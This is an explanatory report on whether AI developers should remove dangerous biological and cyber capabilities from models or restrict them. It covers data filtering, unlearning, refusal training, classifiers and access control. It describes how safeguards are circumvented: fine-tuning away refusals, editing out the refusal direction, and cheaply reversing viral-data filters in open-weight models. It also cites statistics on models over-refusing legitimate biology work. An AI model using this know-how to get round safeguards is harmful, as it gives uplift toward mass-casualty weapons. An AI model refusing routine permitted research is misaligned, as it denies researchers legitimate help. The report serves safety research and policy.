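# Removing Dangerous Capabilities from AI Models or Restricting Their Use: How to Decide

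## What it means to remove a capability or to restrict it

A large AI model learns many skills from its training data, and a few of those skills could help someone do serious harm. A developer can remove a dangerous capability, which means producing a model that does not have it, or restrict it, which means leaving it in the model but controlling who may use it, for what purpose and through which product. The choice is difficult mainly because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses.

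The standard example comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a researcher who had asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the proposal involved modifying the virus to make it more transmissible and more dangerous. Such experiments, known as gain-of-function research, can help scientists develop vaccines, but they can also give an attacker a more dangerous virus. Anthropic blocked the request. The wording alone could hardly reveal its purpose, since a vaccine group and an attacker might write much the same proposal. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users in the five cases Anthropic published had also made an effort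 to disguise the purpose of their research.

To remove the capability, the developer would train a model that knows little or no virology. Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text, have done roughly this by leaving out virology data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Such a model cannot give much help to either the attacker or the vaccine group. If the virology data is still on the web, other people can also fill the gap later by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

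Under restriction, the model keeps its knowledge of virology and the developer tries to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic (2025) described the protections it switched on with its model Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks, which leaves most of biology open. This approach depends on distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones, and current systems do this unevenly. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a biomedical researcher who put a vaccine-design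 question to several models complains about refusals of legitimate work.

### Where a developer can intervene

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts its data well. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Developers can remove or restrict a capability at five points in a model's life, and the earliest is the training data. Data filtering removes documents on a subject from the training set before the model learns from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, listed the usual tools in a June 2025 report: keyword filters, automated classifiers, and models that detect subtler patterns.

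*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods related to filtering. In data curation, the developer lists the abilities the model should have and gathers only data that teaches them. In synthetic data generation, the developer has another model write the training text. All of these methods require the developer to identify almost perfectly which documents give rise to the unwanted skill. If the filter misses too many, the remedy is to retrain the model, which is expensive. A model may also infer dangerous information from harmless material. The Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimization techniques and so helps with a harmful synthesis.

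Once a model has learned something, the developer can try to erase it from the weights through further training, called unlearning. This typically uses a "forget set" of material on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of material on what the model should keep. One common method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a fixed, meaningless direction and penalises any change in its activity on the retain set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a variant that works during the original training by collecting the target knowledge in a designated part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. A single training run yields a version with the dual-use capability and one without it. The experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for the target knowledge, Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles.

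A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, or by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model toward the kind they prefer.

The developer can place filters around the running model. One classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Probes, which take less compute to run, detect warning signs in the model's internal activity. When a filter flags something, the system may block the answer, end the session or pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

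The last point of intervention is access, which developers can control through identity checks, tiers of permission, and staged releases that begin with a small group. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. The Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers, who might get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens for vaccine work. That would address the vaccine group's complaint without loosening the restrictions for everyone.

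### Capability, propensity and behaviour

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). A failed test shows poor performance but may reveal little about competence, so evaluators try to elicit a capability with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning before they conclude that a model lacks it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI, commits signatories to elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could.

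A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted or by default; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same contrast between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing:

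$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only within a band of values. Their example is risk aversion in a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but neither a reckless model nor an over-cautious one will choose it.

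Refusal fits the second pattern. If a model refuses too rarely, it helps the attacker, and if it refuses too often, it turns the vaccine group away. Retraining can make the model refuse more or less often without changing what it knows about viruses.

Behaviour is what the model does on a given occasion, and it depends on the model's capability, its propensity and the software around it. Suppose a user sends the chikungunya request and gets no help. The model may lack the virology knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned to decline. A filter may have stopped the answer, or the account may lack permission. These cases can look the same to the user. Researchers also have trouble telling them apart, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that existing tests of propensity often fail to separate it from capability or refusal mechanisms.

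### Removal and suppression

A developer has removed a capability when it is absent from the weights and the model would have to be taught it again. A suppressed capability is hidden but still in the weights, and someone can easily bring it back. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the core challenge in evaluating control methods is distinguishing removal from suppression, because current benchmarks often miss dormant capabilities. By their account, filters around the model can only suppress capabilities, and refusal training mostly does the same. Data filtering and unlearning could achieve actual removal, though they cite recent evidence that traces of unlearned knowledge survive and can re-emerge.

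Trained refusals restrict a capability without removing it, even though the developer creates them by changing the weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training alters surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities as they were. An attacker can therefore undo the refusals without teaching the model any virology, for example. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) describes another method, in which an attacker who has the weights finds the direction in the model's internal activity that governs refusal and cancels it with a single edit.

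The phrases "in the weights" and "in the policy layer" refer to what someone can recover, not to where the developer intervened. The policy layer is everything that limits a model's use without removing what it has learned, including trained refusals as well as classifiers, account rules and monitoring.

A method's name can also be misleading. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unmodified and redirects the model's internal activity while it runs. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the method cut one model's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it barely changed the score on a general knowledge test. But anyone with the weights can still run the model without the redirection, so the method is suppression in the sense used here.

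Proud and Fram write down what a real removal would have to achieve. Leaving aside a term for numerical precision, their condition has two parts:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

The edited weights are θ. The first part caps the loss of useful capabilities at ε. In the second, a is any attack within the adversary's budget B, f is any way of putting the question, and M is the resulting score on the dangerous capability, which must stay below τ. Because the condition applies to the maximum score, a single attack or question format that raises the score to τ is enough to fail it. A model that refuses or fails to answer a direct question meets only a small part of this condition. In some tests, edited models that had become poor at completing a fact still recognised it in a yes-or-no question.

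The budget B also makes removal a matter of degree. An attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. Proud and Fram therefore take the practical aim to be making capabilities difficult to recover, so that restoring what the developer took out or hid requires a lot of compute, data and skill. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly answer the objection that removal is futile by arguing that even imperfect removal protects against the many adversaries who have limited resources.

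### Two taxonomies of safeguards

Siddiqui and colleagues sort safeguards into three layers by the stage at which they act. Data-based control shapes the training set. Learning-based control changes the weights or the model's internal representations. System-based control puts guardrails on the inputs, outputs and actions of the deployed model. They call all three "capability control", a term that covers both removal and restriction. They want developers to treat it as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. In their view, capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context, while alignment depends on context.

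The Forum lists five types of measure. Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, and behavioural alignment trains how the model responds. Detection and intervention covers filters and monitoring, while access control covers who may use the model and what the model may access. Supporting ecosystem measures help outside defenders, for example by sharing threat information or backing the screening of DNA orders.

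| Intervention | Layer (of three) | Type (of five) | Does the knowledge leave the weights? | What recovery takes for someone who holds the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data filtering | Data | Capability limitation | It never enters, as far as the filter works | Teaching the subject, or supplying the material in the prompt |
| Unlearning | Learning | Capability limitation | That is the aim; often only in part | Often a small fine-tuning run |
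| Trained refusals | Learning | Behavioural alignment | No | A small fine-tuning run or a single edit |
| Filters on the running model | System | Detection and intervention | No | Running the model without them |
| Access rules | System, in part | Access control | No | Nothing more, since the rules bind only the developer's own service |

The most useful disagreement between the schemes is about the middle rows. Siddiqui and colleagues put unlearning and refusal training in one layer because both act on the weights, so they need a further distinction, between removal and suppression, to tell them apart. The Forum separates them by whether the developer aims to change what the model knows or how it responds. This is more convenient for deciding between removal and restriction, but it classifies methods by the developer's aim rather than the result. The Forum concedes that targeted fine-tuning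 on small datasets may restore "unlearned" capabilities.

The European code does not sort its examples of safety mitigations into categories. They include cleaning training data, refusals, filters and staged access, but the list does not mention unlearning by name. The code does require mitigations to be robust enough under attack, given how the provider releases the model.

In its 2025 report, the Forum called for further research into which harmful outputs data filtering alone can prevent and which need additional safeguards. It added that developers were relying more on safeguards applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that unlearning makes models substantially safer but somewhat impairs legitimate uses, and that robust versions are hard to achieve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model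 Risk Management* (2026) says that methods applied after training may be fundamentally limited in how deeply they can remove some knowledge.

### What the choice depends on

Any decision first requires knowing how hard it is to recover a capability after attempted removal and how often restriction fails in use. Much then depends on whether the dangerous capability can be removed without losing useful ones. Virology, for example, is used to design both vaccines and pathogens. This overlap between dangerous and useful capabilities, known as entanglement, determines how much useful capability is lost through removal.

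Severity also matters, as does whether the harm can be undone. A safeguard that occasionally fails may be tolerable if people can repair the harm, but much less so if the harm is an epidemic. Uplift is the relevant measure of the model's contribution, meaning how much more able a person is to cause the harm with the model than without it.

How a model is distributed can rule out some options. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, users can discard the filters, and Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for such models. The remaining criterion is who legitimately needs the capability, and whether the developer can recognise them. If the vaccine group can prove who it is, restriction lets it keep using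 the capability, which removal would not. For some capabilities, there may be no such group, and removing them then does little harm to legitimate users, provided the model keeps related skills.

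## How completely removal works, measured by recovery cost

Because no one can confirm that a skill is missing by inspecting a model's weights, researchers instead try to restore the skill and record what that took. The recovery cost is the compute, data and expertise needed to bring the model to the level it would have reached without the developer's intervention. It ranges from almost nothing, for trained refusals, to the resources needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Most measured recovery costs are near the low end.

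### Filtering a language model's training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering out a dangerous subject. The researchers wanted a language model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. To avoid handling dangerous material, they measured this knowledge with a stand-in, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology called WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote its questions to be harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge a weapon-maker would need.

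To build the filter, a language model extracted a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A simple text search then looked for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main training set, passed without further review. The search takes very little compute, which matters when a training set holds hundreds of millions of documents.

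A keyword list also flags a lot of ordinary biology, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to identify which flagged documents were harmless and could be kept. They compared two versions of the filter. Both used only the keyword list on the main training set, removing 8.42% of its documents. The versions differed in the last phase of training, when developers train a model on a smaller amount of high-quality and specialised text. In that phase, the strong filter again removed everything the list flagged, 9.36% of the documents, while the weak filter also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

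O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension, and general knowledge outside biology. The researchers warn that dropping this much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

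Dangerous knowledge was harder to measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they built a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version. On ordinary multiple choice, they kept more of the knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material.

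O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by trying to reteach the subject, fine-tuning them on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as the models with protections added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the same project, explains, using bomb-making as an example, that a model that never learned a subject can offer little help with it, even if it doesn't refuse.

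But a model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt contains it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right page with a search tool can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is good for isolated facts but weaker where the hard part is combining many documents and applying them to a practical problem, because the filter leaves that general skill in place.

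The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models false biology, as well as keeping them ignorant of the real thing, by mixing false text into the last phase of training. This mostly failed, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### The same test on protein models

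*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on models trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the study in October 2026. Such models are easy to copy and alter because they are small and developers usually release them with open weights.

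The researchers used a common design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size on the full set of about 50 million sequences and on versions with viral proteins removed. The first version excluded every viral protein and every close relative of one (4.8% of the data). The second excluded only the viral proteins (0.88%). The third excluded only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants (0.26%), and the fourth only those from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). The researchers did not train the 3-billion-parameter model on the last two versions.

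Maiwald and colleagues isolated the filter's effect by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered counterpart of the same size. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss on viral proteins was greater in larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score was the ranking's correlation with laboratory results. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised this correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 for the unfiltered models and 0.231 for the filtered ones.

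These averages hide a lot of variation between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family with a statistically clear loss in ranking mutations. For the influenza family, that loss was 0.018, almost nothing. The unfiltered model happened to be best at retroviruses, and a filter can only withhold what a model would otherwise have learned. A developer who looks only at the average could easily believe that a filter covers pathogens it barely affects.

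The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Models of every size recovered by average score, which the researchers defined as matching their unfiltered counterparts. The whole fine-tuning run used 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion in the original training. The recovered models' scores on non-viral proteins fell slightly, by a small fraction of their gain on viral ones. When the researchers later trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model for a further task, its score on viral proteins was within 0.001 of its unfiltered counterpart's, so the recovery does not look superficial.

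Some of the lost ability returned even without the excluded data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear difference between the two remained.

One result favours filtering. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance on the families they kept changed little. The models seem to need examples from a family to predict it well, and they did not readily generalise from other viruses. An attacker therefore needs data on the removed families as well as a rented computer.

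### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues turn their results into money in two steps. The first counts the arithmetic operations in the fine-tuning run:

$$C = (6N + 12Lsd)\,D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The second term is a smaller correction that depends on the model's number of layers L, its width d and the length s of its input sequences. The second step divides C by the hardware's speed and multiplies the result by the rental price. The researchers assume an H100, a standard AI chip, running at 34% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and a price of $4 an hour.

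For the 3-billion-parameter model, full recovery on viral sequences took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The upper figure takes about 20 hours of computing and costs $79. Recovery cost less for the smaller models, and the price rose with model size wherever the measurements were precise enough to show a difference. The researchers think the price could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

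Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filter from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues report in that paper that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, or about 10 chip-hours per full run. At $5 per chip-hour, a run would cost $50, and they conclude that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of compute.

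The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would put the price at $170. The formula supports the lower figure, because its main term gives 12.6 exaFLOPs for 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, or about 10 hours on an H100.

A more serious doubt is whether the attack recovered all of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to do so, while O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist an attack of that length. If performance had not fully recovered by then, full recovery costs more than $50. The extra compute probably would not cost much, since O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that a few thousand more steps would add very little. They also accept that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms.

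O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering by arguing that an attacker would have to find or write the text that the model would learn from, and that this could become the main bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their estimate assumes that a suitable dataset already exists, and they add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

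The $200,000 is a loose guide to an attacker's costs. It covered writing test questions as well as collecting text, but an attacker would need only the text, and wouldn't have to pay for it if someone else had already published it. But O'Brien and colleagues say that no one yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it. For text, the compute part of the recovery cost is small and fairly well known, but the data part could be anywhere from zero to a large sum.

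### When the missing data is public

Viral sequences are a good test of the data argument because scientists share them openly. The developers of two well-known open-weight models left them out of the training data. Evo 2 is a DNA model that can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses dangerous to people. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of regulated pathogens and toxins. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call this kind of exclusion the default safeguard for genome models.

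According to Maiwald and colleagues, excluding viral data from training made ESM3-open, as released, substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins and did little damage elsewhere. Evo 2 as released also performs poorly on human viruses.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. The model became slightly better at predicting these unseen genomes, but the improvement over a control model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, was not statistically significant. In a second test, the models had to pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies, though none of them had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and the released model did no better than chance. A specialised tool that is already available scored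 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore partly recovered a weak ability. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, easily obtained 10.2 million distinct sequences from viruses found in humans from a public repository. When they left out one species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on its close relatives, the model soon predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Recovery was much harder when they left out a whole genus, the next level up in classification. In one viral family, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing genus by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. As with the protein models,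 the attacker needs data fairly close to the target.

Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers never filtered out viruses. The table compares the costs of these recoveries, all calculated at $4 per H100-hour.

| Model and source | What fine-tuning restored | H100-hours | Cost |
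| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein model, 650 million parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | Prediction of proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | Ranking of mutations in viral proteins | 4.0–5.9 | $16–23 |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | Prediction of viral proteins | 12–20 | $47–79 |
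| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues) | Prediction of a missing species, learned from its relatives | 0.72 | $3 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues) | Most of the gap in ranking mutations in human viruses | 28.9 | $116 |

The rows for the protein models are stronger evidence than the results for Evo 2, because each filtered protein model can be compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. No one has published a version of Evo 2 trained with the virus data included, so nobody knows how much ability the filtering removed.

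Wei and colleagues also found signs that the filter had let some knowledge through. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal activity. Without fine-tuning Evo 2, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as good as the fine-tuned model. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model but didn't show in its normal output. If so, the developers partly suppressed a capability they meant to remove.

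But part of that score comes from the probe's own training on 5,600 labelled mutations. The same method reached about 0.10 on a text model that had never trained on DNA sequences, so only the margin above that can count as knowledge inside Evo 2. Wei and colleagues also stress that the correlations are modest throughout and that their results do not show Evo 2 to be a real-world threat.

Expertise, the remaining part of the recovery cost, is also becoming easier to obtain. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) reports that an AI engineer with no background in biology, working with a coding agent, partly reversed Evo 2's filter in a weekend for about $760.

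The data argument mostly fails for viral sequences because anyone can download the missing material, so an attacker needs only some computing time and skill to undo the filter's effect. The argument can still hold for knowledge that nobody has published, or that takes an expert to collect and explain. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their calculation because most relevant viral data is public, but they say that leaving it out may be wrong for other kinds of model. A developer considering a filter should therefore ask how easily an outsider could reassemble the filtered documents.

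### How much the filter catches, and what happens at scale

All of this assumes that the filter caught most of the relevant material in the first place. The results from Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, were more modest than those of O'Brien and colleagues. The team, at Anthropic, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. On questions about such weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

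$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

About two thirds of the measurable knowledge survived. The unfiltered model had little of it to begin with, so it is hard to apply the result to a much stronger model. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test how easily fine-tuning would reverse the filter's effect.

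The researchers compared six classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The best was a large model following written instructions, but it was too expensive to run over the whole training set. They tried using it only to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, but models trained on the resulting data showed slightly more weapons knowledge than models trained with no filter. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and checking what it learned.

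Filtering whole documents may also be too coarse. A long page on farming can hold two sentences about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They either stopped the model from learning to predict the unwanted tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

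They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. With token replacement, the largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, as Maiwald and colleagues later found for proteins. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions.

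The 7,000 figure describes how weak the model is in the removed subject when training ends, not the recovery cost. An attacker who fine-tunes the model starts from weights that already handle language, reasoning and biology, and has to supply only the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that their larger models needed less fine-tuning data to recover, as a share of the original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with size. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in training setup. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. The absolute recovery cost matters more to a defender, and in the protein models it rose with model size.

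Rathi and Radford could still train refusals after filtering. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model can refuse without understanding the subject because it only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It could not reliably tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not use this method to block some medical topics and allow others. Filtering for toxicity is a different problem because toxic text uses words and ideas that appear throughout the training data.

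### Why unlearning mostly suppresses

Unlearning modifies a finished model, whereas filtering requires a developer to train a new one, so unlearning costs far less and can address dangers discovered after training. Besides misdirecting the model's internal activity, developers can train it to get worse at predicting the unwanted material while continuing to train it on everything else, or they can train it on wrong answers. All of these methods can lower test scores, but in 2024 it was still unclear whether a lower score meant that the information was gone.

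Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning really removed the answer, the final weights would look the same, apart from random variation, whichever year was correct. In symbols:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

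Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If it is zero, nothing can be learned about the answer from the weights.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to estimate it. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Since the facts are independent, learning the first group cannot teach the model the second. If the model can answer questions about the second group again, the information must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

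Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities roughly intact. The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery, because it compares raw accuracies on multiple-choice questions, and a model without the relevant knowledge would still get some of them right. Even so, accuracy returned close to its original level, and the obvious explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the models' knowledge without removing it.

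Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning appeared to work better on facts they had recently added by fine-tuning. Researchers often test unlearning on such facts because they are easy to control. Those tests may therefore overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from a model's main training, the usual source of dangerous knowledge.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider literature and reaches much the same view. Unlearning methods typically mask a capability and leave the underlying patterns in the network largely unchanged. Models can relearn the material quickly, in some experiments after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. Methods designed to resist this tend to be expensive or unstable, or to damage the model's ordinary abilities.

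Barez and colleagues warn that after unlearning, a model may work out dangerous things from the harmless knowledge it keeps, a worry the Frontier Model Forum also raises about filtering. They argue that a fact can be fairly local, while a capability usually comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. The protein results suggest that this is less of a concern where a skill depends on specific data, as with an unfamiliar family of viruses, than where general principles are enough.

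In newer experiments, Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with filtering directly by fine-tuning both kinds of model on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model, and the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues had reported. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so developers can't rely on either ratio to hold in other settings. Rathi and Radford also found that unlearning lost robustness with scale faster than filtering did, which suggests that the gap would widen in larger models. Collecting the unwanted knowledge in a removable module is an attempt to get the benefit of filtering without training twice.

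Suppression can still block an attack that filtering does not. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from answering biothreat questions when the answer was in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But circuit breaking on its own was fragile, and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to undo it. Models with both protections resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one, but no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the missing text.

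## How restriction at the policy layer works and where it fails

The recovery costs above are for an attacker who holds the weights. Most users of a large commercial model never have them. As long as the developer keeps the weights private, users have to send their requests to the developer's computers, where all the safeguards in the policy layer can act on them.

### The path of a request

Suppose a hosted model receives the chikungunya proposal described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind. But it has only the conversation as evidence, so it cannot check a user's claim to work for a vaccine group. In one malware case from the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten clearly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when no single session showed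 the work's purpose.

The input and output classifiers provide a separate check. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The classifiers work from the same text as the model, so they add no information about who the user is. But the developer can train them for this one job and replace them without changing the main model.

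When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026, does this, so the user still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the fallback for biology is now Opus 5, which has less biological ability and so cannot help an attacker as much. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, its fallback at the time, because the classifiers were good at detecting such work. A user who triggers the classifiers therefore gets answers close to those of a model without the capability, although the capability is still in Fable 5's weights.

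Account monitoring can use information that no single conversation contains, such as where logins come from, which accounts belong together and what a user asked last week. Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya request based on its text, but only the investigation that followed revealed that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Monitoring needs stored data, though, and some services that offer Claude don't store any.

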